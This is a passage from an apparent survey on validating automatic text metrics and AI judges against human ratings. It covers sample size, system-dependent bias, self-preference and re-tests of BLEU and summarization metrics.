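Research on summarization metrics also supports the view that the width of the score range affects agreement more than the quality of the summaries does. Peyrard reported in 2019 that metrics disagree with one another about high-scoring summaries. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on hundreds of computer-generated summaries per document, split into thirds by their average score across the metrics. On summaries from the TAC contests, the tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Peyrard had compared the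 top part with the full range, which differ in width as well as quality. When Bhandari and colleagues compared ranges of equal width, they found no clear trend in agreement from low to high scores. They measured agreement between metrics on single summaries, so their results do not show how well any metric matches human judgments.

Settling the question for translation required more systems. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (Wu, Cohen and Sennrich, 2024) got them from Google Translate, using its translations of the same 1,371 sentences collected every week from May 2018 to March 2024. Treating versions about a month apart as separate systems gave 56 to 63 systems for each of 12 language pairs.

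The study had no human ratings of these translations, so it assumed that newer versions of a translation system were better, because companies usually test changes on people before releasing them. A metric was right about a pair of versions if it scored the newer one higher. The study compared only versions less than a year apart, because large improvements over several years would have made the task too easy. Over all pairs, COMET-22 was right 73.9% of the time and BLEU 68.2%.

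Wu and colleagues then moved windows of 24 to 40 systems from the oldest versions to the newest. Each metric's accuracy clearly fell in at least 7 of the 12 language pairs and stayed level or rose in the others. On English to German, the metrics trained on human ratings became more accurate, while BLEU and chrF became less so. Wu and colleagues took the results as support for the 2019 finding.

The windows were large enough to avoid the large swings seen with four systems, but they overlapped heavily. With 56 to 63 systems, the earliest and latest windows of 36 share 9 to 16 systems, so each trend is little more than a comparison of two separate groups of systems.

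The decline could also have occurred because Google Translate improved more slowly in later years, making versions a few months apart more alike. Limiting the time between versions does not keep the difference in quality constant. If some later versions were no better than earlier ones, even a perfect metric would have appeared to lose accuracy. The study therefore gives good evidence that these metrics often became worse at telling newer versions from older ones, but it does not show whether the cause was the high quality of the translations or the small differences between versions.

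Strong systems in the same comparison are often close together, so someone choosing between two of them may have little need to know whether metrics fail because the translations are good or because the differences are small. The cause matters more to someone trying to fix the problem. Better metrics are needed if the cause is good translations, but more test items and more careful human ratings may also help if it is small differences.

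### Benchmarks compared on subsets of models

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, ran a much larger set of experiments on the choice of systems. They collected results from more than 40 language model benchmarks and measured how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models that both had tested. Developers often cite agreement with an established benchmark as evidence that a new one is valid.

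These experiments compare benchmarks with each other, whereas validating a grader means comparing it with people. One pair comes close to a grader validation, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes and MT-Bench ranks them by an AI judge's marks on a fixed set of questions. The tau between the two rankings ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared, so a researcher could have reported either mediocre or nearly perfect agreement.

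Across all the benchmarks, tau varied widely between random subsets of models. Its standard deviation approached 0.25 for the smallest subsets and shrank as the subsets grew. The Fisher-type formula gives about the same figure, 0.24, for six models and a tau of 0.7. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models and preferably more.

They also compared random subsets with sets of the same number of models next to each other in the ranking, such as those ranked third to seventh. The adjacent models gave lower agreement on average, and the difference was largest for small sets. Agreement was lower because adjacent models are harder to put in order, not because of sample size.

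Perlitz and colleagues then compared agreement among models from different parts of the ranking. Average tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 among those in the middle and about 0.3 among the strongest. Agreement was not lowest among the strongest models, as it should have been if benchmarks failed mainly on them. The weakest models also had the most widely spread scores, which probably explains much of their higher agreement. Spread does not explain the difference between the middle and strongest models, and Perlitz and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from that difference.

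The results also depended on the choice of coefficient and established benchmark. Pearson's coefficient was typically about 0.2 higher than tau for the same pair of benchmarks, yet some researchers apply a single threshold, such as 0.8, to both. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but 0.57 with MT-Bench.

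Perlitz and colleagues recommend making the results more consistent by sampling more models at random from the whole range and averaging several established benchmarks into one reference. Together with a more careful choice of coefficient, these changes cut the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10. The scores from a wide random sample are steadier partly because the sample contains many pairs of models that are easy to rank, so the scores are less informative about similar models. Perlitz and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting agreement separately for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models.

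One proposed alternative to a fixed threshold is to compare a new benchmark's agreement with a reference to the agreement other benchmarks reach with the same reference. The new benchmark passes unless its agreement is more than one standard deviation below their average. This adjusts for the range of models, since a set of models that raises one benchmark's agreement will usually raise the others' too. But the standard is only relative, so if the agreement scores were normally distributed, about 84% of existing benchmarks would pass, however poor they were as a group.

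## Graders that favour some systems over others

Closely matched systems are hard to rank even when a grader treats them all alike, and many graders favour some systems over others. An AI judge may reward one developer's style, and a text metric may reward phrasing that one translation system produces. The same score then corresponds to different human ratings depending on which system produced the output, which is called system dependence.

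### One score, two meanings

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) used the Chinese-to-English data from WMT's 2023 contest to measure system dependence. Experts had marked the errors in translations by 15 systems. Each error lowered the score by an amount that depended on its severity, so a flawless translation scored 0 and a poor one well below 0. The metric was XCOMET, a neural network whose scores correlated best with the human ratings in the contest.

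Among translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7, those from Lan-BridgeMT, which the experts rated the best system, had an average human score of −5.2, while those from NLLB-Greedy, which the experts rated the worst, averaged −10.2.

For each system k, let f_k(m) be the average human score of those of its translations that the metric scores at m. Averaging f_k over all the system's metric scores gives back its human average:

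E[h_k] = E[f_k(m_k)]

Let f_G be the same kind of map for all the systems pooled together. Ranking systems by their average metric score assumes that this one global map fits every system, so that f_G = f₁ = f₂ = … = f_K. The expected deviation measures how far the assumption fails for system k over its N translations:

ED(k) = (1/N) Σ f_G(m_k) − (1/N) Σ f_k(m_k)

The first term is the human average that the global map predicts for the system, and the second is its actual human average. A positive deviation means the metric overrates the system. The system dependence score, SysDep, is the highest deviation minus the lowest. It describes the worst case, in which the most overrated system is compared with the most underrated one.

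The estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit f_G to the pooled data, here 1,177 sentences per system with both human and metric scores. von Däniken and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the points, and averaged the fits from 200 bootstrap samples.
2. Apply f_G to every sentence that the metric scored for a system (1,976 here) and average the results.
3. Subtract the system's human average.

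The table lists the systems in the experts' order.

| System | Human average | Predicted by the global map | Deviation | XCOMET rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | −2.92 | −0.82 | 2 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 | −2.80 | −0.49 | 1 |
| Yishu | −3.23 | −3.18 | 0.05 | 4 |
| ONLINE-B | −3.39 | −3.19 | 0.20 | 5 |
| HW-TSC | −3.40 | −3.08 | 0.32 | 3 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.79 | −3.81 | −0.03 | 8 |
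| ONLINE-Y | −3.79 | −3.48 | 0.31 | 6 |
| ONLINE-G | −3.86 | −3.61 | 0.25 | 7 |
| ONLINE-W | −4.06 | −4.17 | −0.10 | 9 |
| ZengHuiMT | −4.23 | −4.14 | 0.09 | 10 |
| IOL-Research | −4.59 | −4.25 | 0.34 | 11 |
| ONLINE-M | −5.43 | −4.91 | 0.53 | 15 |
| ANVITA | −6.08 | −4.60 | 1.48 | 13 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | −6.36 | −4.73 | 1.63 | 14 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | −4.58 | 2.00 | 12 |

The deviations run from −0.82 to 2.00, so SysDep is 2.82. NLLB-Greedy rises from 15th place to 12th and passes ONLINE-M, which the experts rated 1.14 points higher. XCOMET underrates the top two systems, but it underrates Lan-BridgeMT more, so they swap places. ONLINE-A has the smallest deviation but still drops two places, because XCOMET overrates two systems that are almost equal to it.

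XCOMET reversed only 10 of the 105 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.81. A validation that reported nothing else would look very good.

### Noise that resembles favoritism

In the table, XCOMET underrates the two best systems and overrates the three worst by the largest margins. Ordinary noise produces the same pattern, even in a grader that treats every system alike.

The noisy grader described earlier gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong, whichever system wrote the answer. System A answers 70% of items correctly and system B 60%. Of the answers the grader passes, 88% of A's are correct (52.5 of 60) and 82% of B's (45 of 55). A pass is weaker evidence of a correct answer for B because B gives more wrong answers that the grader can pass by mistake. The global map predicts 66% for A and 64% for B, so A looks underrated by about 4 points and B overrated by about 4, even though the grader treats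 both systems alike.

A grader can have a high SysDep merely because it is weak. If its scores carried no information, the global map would predict the same average for every system, and SysDep would equal the gap between the best and worst human averages, which is 4.47 here. BLEU's SysDep was 4.23, and a baseline that scored each system by its name plus random noise had 4.53.

Fitting a straight line to the human and predicted averages in the table roughly separates the two effects. The line has a slope of 0.48, so the predictions shrink the gaps between systems by about half, which alone would leave the order unchanged. The remaining errors run from −0.50 for ONLINE-M to 0.37 for NLLB-Greedy, a range of 0.87 instead of 2.82. That is still enough to reverse those two systems, because the gap between them shrinks from 1.14 to 0.54.

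The English-to-German results give better evidence that XCOMET really favored certain systems. AIRC was the worst system by far, with a human average of −14.2, so noise should have led XCOMET to overrate it most, but its deviation was only 0.57. The two NLLB systems had better human averages, −9.5 and −10.8, but larger deviations, 1.14 and 1.79. XCOMET overrated both NLLB systems in all three language pairs in the study.

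GEMBA-MQM, an AI judge, ranked all 12 English-to-German systems in the same order as the experts, but its SysDep was 2.57, not much lower than XCOMET's 2.83. SysDep can help find systems that a grader may treat differently, but it doesn't show by itself whether this makes the ranking less accurate.

von Däniken and colleagues also checked whether chance in the choice of sentences could explain the deviations. They split one system's ratings into random halves ten times and treated the 20 halves as if they were separate systems. On Chinese to English, the largest SysDep that any metric reached this way was 1.14, below the smallest value between real systems, 1.58. On English to German, with only 460 rated sentences per system, some metrics showed larger differences between halves of one system than between different systems. The test addresses sampling noise only. Two halves of one system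 have the same average quality, so the shrinking effect cannot appear in it.

### Why more items leave the error in place

Grading more items does not reduce an error that depends on which system is being graded. Suppose two systems receive the same metric scores, but at every metric score people would rate the first system C points higher than the second. The metric would show a tie no matter how many sentences it scored.

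The table assumes that errors are normally distributed, that two systems differ by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that the noise on a single item has a standard deviation of 30 points. It compares a grader that treats all systems alike with one whose errors specific to each system have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Items per system | Correct order, no system-specific error | Correct order, system-specific error of 3 points |
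|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 67% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 68% |

Human ratings show the deviation of each system in the validation, but the deviation of a new system is unknown until people rate it. Von Däniken and colleagues compare grading a new system to applying a classifier in a new domain.

If the new system is of the same general kind as the n old ones, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 deviations. The chance that it is higher or lower than every earlier deviation is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is one in three after five systems, one in five after nine and one in eight after fifteen.

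A small validation also gives a poor estimate of how large such deviations usually are. With five systems and normally distributed deviations, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value. SysDep uses the range of the deviations, which tends to grow as systems are added, from an average of 2.3 standard deviations with five systems to 3.5 with fifteen. A grader tested on five systems will therefore usually seem fairer than the same grader tested on fifteen.

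### Judge bias across 63 systems

*JuStRank*, the study in which Gera and colleagues ran 48 judges on 63 systems, has enough systems to compare how unevenly different judges treat them. For 59 of the systems the researchers also had human votes, which gave them win rates for 968 pairs. A judge's bias towards system a is the average difference, over its opponents b, between the judge's win rate and the human one:

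B_a = average over b of [WR_judge(a, b) − WR_human(a, b)]

Many judges exaggerate the difference between two systems. When people preferred the stronger system in about 80% of votes, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it in more than 90% of comparisons. This would look like favouritism towards strong systems, the opposite of the pattern in the XCOMET data. To correct for it, Gera and colleagues fitted a cumulative beta distribution, with both parameters equal to α, to each judge's win rates. A judge with α = 1 does not exaggerate, and a higher α means a more decisive judge. They then recalculated the bias using the fitted win rate instead of the human one. The standard deviation of this corrected bias across systems, δ, measures how unevenly a judge treats them.

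Judges with a higher δ tended to rank the systems less well. The correlation between δ and tau was −0.56, so δ accounted for about 31% of the variation in tau. Decisiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with tau and almost none with δ. The link between δ and tau is partly built in, because both use votes from the same site. The 48 judges were also not independent, since 40 of them were ten language models, each used with four prompt formats.

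Some biases were common to most judges. Many of them ranked Athene-70B first, well above its place in the human ranking. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. The judges may share a bias towards certain styles. Or Athene-70B may have done better on the 500 test prompts than on the different set of prompts that people voted on. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

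Gera and colleagues also point out that two judges with the same tau can rank systems differently. One may misrank Athene-70B and the other a different system, and a user who plans to grade a relative of Athene-70B would want to know which judge makes the first error.

### How the judge's instructions change the ranking

Gao and colleagues compared ways of using an AI judge on 18 systems, with the Chatbot Arena ranking as the human reference. They varied the prompts given to the systems, the judge model, the form of the verdict and the method of combining verdicts. They list 96 such combinations for four of the judge models, with taus ranging from 0.11 to 0.87.

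On the same systems and prompts, Llama-3.1-70B had a tau of 0.82 when it picked the better of two answers, but 0.48 when it scored each answer and the researchers averaged the scores. Smaller judges tended to give most answers nearly the same score, which made their averages almost useless for ranking. A tau therefore applies only to the procedure that was tested, and if a team later changes how the grader gives its verdicts, the changed grader has not been validated.

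The study also tested close competitors. Unlike earlier work, it excluded pairs whose confidence intervals in the human ranking overlapped, so people had clearly separated every remaining pair. GPT-4o's tau on one set of prompts still fell by about 25 points when only systems within roughly 40 rating points of each other were compared. Uncertainty in the human ranking is unlikely to explain that drop, but random error by the judge or uneven treatment of the systems could.

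A more encouraging result comes from Gao and colleagues, who ranked 12 judge models by how well each ordered the systems, then ranked them again on a data set with different systems and prompts. The two rankings were very similar. But the judges varied widely in quality, with Spearman coefficients from −0.13 to 0.91 on one set of prompts, and similar rankings are easier to get when judges differ that much. *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges on single verdicts, found that a judge could move by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

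### Five judges on nine systems

Besides registering their predictions, Han and Kim froze their analysis code before collecting the main verdicts. Their contests come from a data set of 140,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, held between April and July 2025, that accompanied LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. They added systems in order of how many contests each had, ending up with nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. They kept only contests in which the voter had picked a winner, and used 4,000 of them for the main analysis.

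Each judge saw every contest twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. The researchers recorded a win only if the judge chose the same system both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie, unless a verdict was missing.

| Judge | Developer | Kappa with voters | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.67 |
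| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Majority of the five | | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The study's first registered hypothesis was that the median tau would be above 0.8 and the median kappa below 0.6. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. The 95% interval for the median tau, 0.56 to 0.72, comes from resampling contests, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of systems.

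Nine systems were too few for the study to tell a judge with random errors from one that favors a particular company. All five taus fit Han and Kim's simulation of random errors. Even Luna's did, because Luna agreed with voters only slightly more than chance would predict, and a judge with such low agreement would scramble the ranking even if it favored no company.

To distinguish the two kinds of judge, Han and Kim looked at individual contests in which exactly one system came from a given company. They calculated how much higher the judge scored that system than the voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

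| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own company minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.19 |

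Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's three systems, which voters had ranked in the last three places. Eighteen of the 36 pairs match an Anthropic system with another company's, so a judge that moved the three to the top and changed nothing else would have a tau of 0. Luna reversed 15 pairs, and this preference probably accounts for most of them. Opus and Sonnet showed the same preference less strongly, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, whereas voters had ranked it seventh.

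The good results of Haiku and Flash-Lite are harder to interpret. Both favored Google and OpenAI, whose systems held the first four places in the human ranking, and both marked down the other three companies. This pattern could come from a decisive judge with no company bias, which would exaggerate the differences that voters saw, or from a judge biased toward Google's and OpenAI's style. The biased judge would have an excellent tau on these nine systems but would overrate a weak model from either company.

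The table also covers few systems per company. Mistral and Alibaba had one each, so it is impossible to tell from their columns whether a judge was biased against the company's style or just against that model.

More verdicts helped some judges and not others. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs in which voters had favored one system by a clear margin, and drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 contests to find the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples favored the same system as the full set of votes. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Luna did not reach 95% at any size on 16 pairs, Opus on eight and Sonnet on six. On those pairs, the judge either favored the system that voters had not, or gave a win rate too close to one half.

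The study relied on a single vote per contest, cast by an anonymous visitor, and such votes reflect taste more than correctness. The two larger Anthropic judges matched the voters less well than the small one did, but this may only mean that they applied different standards. The researchers had planned to include a sixth judge, an open-weight model. They dropped it because it required another hosting account, but by then they had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges. They also ran Luna with its reasoning switched off, so they cannot tell whether the model or that setting caused its poor results.

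### Preference for a judge's own answers

The best-known suspected cause of system dependence in AI judges is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. In September 2026, Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English contests from that year. According to Han and Kim's summary, most of the judges favored both their own answers and those of sibling models.

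A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to account for differences in quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own outputs and those of related models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Stronger models often showed more self-preference, so using a stronger judge may not solve the problem.

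Measurements of self-preference can be misleading. A judge that often accepts wrong answers will also accept its own, so researchers need to compare how often it accepts wrong answers from other models. Using this baseline in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that only 51% of the self-preference findings they examined stayed statistically significant. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues found some cases of self-preference but no consistent effect across prompt formats.

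In the nine-system study, the company that made a judge also does not reliably predict which systems the judge favored. Luna, from OpenAI, favored Anthropic's systems more than any Anthropic judge did. Haiku, from Anthropic, marked down Anthropic's systems. Flash-Lite, from Google, favored Google's systems, but Haiku favored them nearly as much, so most of Flash-Lite's preference may have nothing to do with its origin. Some judges do seem to favor their own company's systems, but excluding those systems from a comparison would remove only part of the uneven treatment.

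A validation can detect a judge's self-preference only if it includes systems related to the judge. Otherwise, the bias doesn't affect the judge's tau. It first matters when someone uses the judge to compare the judge's successor with a competitor.

### Agreement between judges in place of human labels

People who have no human labels often check an AI judge against a second judge from another company, hoping that the two have different biases and that a conclusion they share is therefore probably right. Han and Kim tested this with their three low-cost judges, one from each company, on 23 pairs of systems between which voters had found a significant difference. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the voters'. Coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which the judge reaches a significant conclusion.

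| Source of the conclusion | Correct conclusions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Majority of all five judges | 20 of 21 | 0.95 | 91% |

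Requiring two judges to agree raised precision from 0.80 to 0.90 on average, which supported the study's second hypothesis. All of the gain came from Luna. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed six of its seven wrong conclusions and kept all seven correct ones.

Adding Luna to Haiku made the results worse. It discarded 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions but kept its one wrong conclusion, because Luna made the same mistake. Adding Flash-Lite changed nothing, because it made that mistake too. Without human labels, a user cannot tell these situations apart. Luna's disagreements with Haiku would show that one of them was unreliable, but not which one.

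Judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same contests. In contests where all three low-cost judges picked a winner, all three opposed the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Arena found something similar with twelve judges, where the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve chose the same answer.

These figures suggest shared bias, but noisy votes could also produce them. Suppose that a quarter of votes go against what most readers would prefer, and that three equally good judges each depart from that majority preference 15% of the time, independently of one another. All three would then oppose the voter in about 16% of contests, although multiplying their separate disagreement rates would predict only 3.4%. This is a rough illustration, because the real judges were not equally good. Han and Kim also decline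 to call the pattern shared bias. When votes are pooled for each pair of systems, which averages out most of the noise, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

Rerunning the same judge is an even weaker check than adding a second one. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use that gave almost the same verdicts when rerun, with a reliability above 0.95, but clearly favored answers based on their position. In the nine-system study, Luna gave the same verdict all three times in 81% of the contests used to test consistency, but its ranking was barely related to the voters'. Han and Kim suggest that a small set of human labels would identify the unsuitable judge more directly than further verdicts from any of the judges.

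## Text metrics that failed on later kinds of system

Years after several text metrics were first validated, researchers collected human ratings of a new kind of system, and these ratings did not always support the original conclusions.

Let r be the correlation found in the first validation, ρ_old the correlation over all systems of the kind it sampled, and ρ_new the correlation over the systems that people later scored with the metric. The drop has two parts:

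r − ρ_new = (r − ρ_old) + (ρ_old − ρ_new)

The first part is sampling error, including any luck that led someone to choose the metric. The second part is a change in the population of systems. Testing more systems of the old kind reduces only the first part. A later re-test usually measures only the sum of the two.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 and validated it on five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three from commercial systems and two from people. Two panels of ten judges, one of English speakers and one of Chinese speakers, rated a sample of the sentences. BLEU ranked the five sets in the same order as the judges did, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

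For Pearson's coefficient, the standard error on Fisher's z scale is 1/√(n − 3). With five systems, that gives an interval of 0.85 to 1.00 around the first correlation and 0.51 to 1.00 around the second. These intervals are optimistic, because the formula assumes a joint normal distribution and the five systems formed two clusters. The three machines had BLEU scores between 0.05 and 0.09, and the two people had 0.19 and 0.26, so the difference between people and machines accounted for about 90% of the variance. A score that separated people from machines but ordered each group at random would still have ranked all five correctly one time in twelve. More commercial systems would have shown how well BLEU separates one machine from another, which is hard to judge from three.

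*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined a case where BLEU had gone wrong, a 2005 Arabic-to-English contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. Seven entries had human ratings, and the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Even if BLEU had ordered the other six perfectly, its Kendall's tau with the human ranking would have been only 0.52.

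English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the misjudged entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from automatic phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrase pairs learned from existing translations. All six systems were trained on the same texts, and most were tuned to raise BLEU. The squared correlation between BLEU and ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) was 0.14 across all seven entries and 0.87 without the edited one. For fluency, it was 0.002 across all seven and 0.74 without the edited one.

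One pair of translations shows how the error arose. The reference translation said that Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference. The edited entry had "will not attend", which is correct but gets no credit from BLEU because it counts only exact matches. The entry that BLEU ranked second garbled the sentence and left out the boycott. Both sentences shared about the same number of word sequences with the reference, but the judges gave the edited entry's sentence 4s and 5s out of five and the other 2s and 3s.

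BLEU also tolerates scrambled word order. If a translation has k words and b of its two-word sequences match a reference, one can cut it wherever a sequence fails to match and rearrange the pieces in (k − b)! ways without lowering the score. In an example with 18 words and 10 matches, this gives 8!, or 40,320, orderings. Real systems of the same type rarely differ in this way, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal the weakness.

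Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran their own test with Systran, which translated using hand-written rules. They trained one statistical system on 14 to 15 million words of French and English from the European Parliament, and a second on a small fraction of that text, chosen so that the system's BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. Systran had the lowest BLEU score, but the judges' ratings showed that this score badly underrated it. The statistical systems were trained on the same proceedings that the test sentences came from, which probably helped them match the reference translations.

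These failures came mostly from applying metrics to kinds of system they had not been validated on. Six phrase-based systems are too few to estimate the correlation among such systems precisely (the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.99). Testing more of them would have narrowed the interval, but even a hundred more would not have shown how well BLEU works on Systran. The resulting advice was to use BLEU to track changes to one system or compare systems built in similar ways, but not to compare radically different ones.

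BLEU's later results don't establish a steady decline, because they use different measures, languages and kinds of human rating. In the 2021 comparison with COMET, BLEU matched the human order on about three quarters of pairs. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2024 translation contest, BLEU's average agreement with people over six tasks was 0.589, against 0.725 for the best metric and 0.513 for a baseline that used only the source text, not the translation. BLEU ranked low in 2024 partly because competing metrics had improved. The contrast within the 2005 contest is stronger evidence that the type of system matters, because the raters and texts were the same for every entry.

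### Summarization metrics and neural summarizers

The first validation of BLEU used so few systems that it is hard to tell whether the metric's later failures came from sampling error or from a change in the population of systems. Summarization metrics offer a better test, because researchers had validated many of them on the TAC contests, and TAC 2008 alone had 58 systems.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, repeated the validation on 25 neural summarizers, creating the REALSumm collection. Eleven copied sentences from the article (extractive) and 14 wrote new ones (abstractive). The researchers split each of 100 reference summaries into about ten short facts, and four crowd workers marked which facts appeared in each system's summary. Discarding the least consistent worker's marks for each article left 7,742 annotations.

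The metrics ranked very differently on the later systems than on the TAC data, where MoverScore and JS-2 had been significantly better than the rest. MoverScore measures how far apart two texts are in a language model's numerical representation of their words, and JS-2 compares how often each two-word sequence occurs in the two texts. On the extractive neural systems, both had correlations of about 0.1 or less with human judgments. ROUGE-2, which had done poorly on TAC 2009, was significantly better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on all 25 systems together.

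More systems from the old contests would not have prevented this, since TAC already had more systems than almost any other validation. But the new sample is too small to show precisely how bad the failure was. MoverScore's correlation on the 11 extractive systems was 0.05, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.63. A result of 0.05 or lower would occur about 0.15% of the time if the true correlation among such systems were 0.8, and about 8% of the time if it were 0.5. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a high true correlation but compatible with a mediocre one. Only more extractive systems of the new kind would narrow the estimate.

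MoverScore also ranked the extractive summaries of a single article fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. It did worse after averaging over articles, whereas a noisy grader does better. This is probably because the summaries of one article differ a lot, while the systems' averages over 100 articles differ little, so a small bias for or against a system can change the ranking. On these 11 systems, no metric was significantly better than another.

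The two validations differed in more than the systems they tested. TAC summaries each covered several documents and were compared with several references, whereas summaries in the newer data each covered one news article and were compared with one reference. The human ratings were also collected differently. The results show that conclusions from TAC did not hold in the new setting, but not how much of the change was due to the neural systems.

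In a second re-test, *SummEval* (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020) evaluated 14 metrics on neural summaries of articles from the same news collection, using expert and crowd raters. BERTScore did well on SummEval and ROUGE on REALSumm, which suggests caution even about metrics that do well in a re-test. Small samples and different rating procedures can explain the difference, but a change from old to new systems cannot, because both sets contain neural summarizers of the same period.

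The old contests had produced similar disagreements. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) lists three earlier studies that each recommended a different variant of ROUGE. One recommended ROUGE-4, another recommended ROUGE-2 with common words like "the" included, and the third recommended ROUGE-2 with them left out. When researchers compare so many variants on a limited set of contests, one can come out best by luck. More systems of the old kind would have reduced that risk.

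### Metrics that disagree about good summaries

Peyrard mainly argued that most TAC summaries were worse than those newer systems produced, so nobody had validated the metrics on summaries of the quality they now had to score. No human ratings of better summaries existed, so the study measured whether the metrics agreed with each other. A search program generated about 1,763 summaries per topic, aiming for a high score on one of five metrics at a time. Peyrard kept the summaries that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric, about 102 per topic.

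| Metric compared with ROUGE-2 | Tau on human-rated TAC summaries | Tau on the high-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|
| JS-2 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| S3, trained on human ratings | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-WE, which allows similar words to match | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L, based on the longest shared sequence of words | 0.53 | −0.19 |

If the metrics disagree this much, at least some of them must also disagree with human ratings. In a later reply, Bhandari and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the narrow range of scores. Peyrard had anticipated that objection, pointing out that the high-scoring summaries covered about as much of the full range of scores (38%) as the human-rated ones (35%).

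The way Peyrard selected summaries may also account for a good deal of the negative taus. Peyrard kept a summary if it scored well on any one metric, which removed those that scored badly on all of them. This selection alone lowers the correlation between metrics. For example, if two metrics are unrelated and only summaries in the top fifth on at least one are kept, the correlation between the metrics among those summaries is −0.57. The effect would be weaker for real metrics, which are positively correlated before selection.

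Settling the matter required human ratings of strong summarizers, and REALSumm supplied some. Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 correlated highly with human ratings even when only the best few were compared. When extractive and abstractive systems were compared together, every metric's correlation fell as the comparison narrowed to fewer top systems, and some became negative. Bhandari and colleagues ran no significance tests on these results because there were so few data points. Still, the pattern resembles BLEU's, in that a metric could rank good systems of one type but fail when the types were mixed.

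### Learned metrics and translations by language models

By 2024, the leading translation metrics were neural networks trained on human ratings, and many of the systems they scored were general-purpose language models. This looks like the kind of change that had made BLEU fail, so Freitag and colleagues made its effect the main question of that year's metrics contest. Professional translators or trained raters marked errors in translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Counting the human translations, these language pairs had 19, 15 and 15 entries, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

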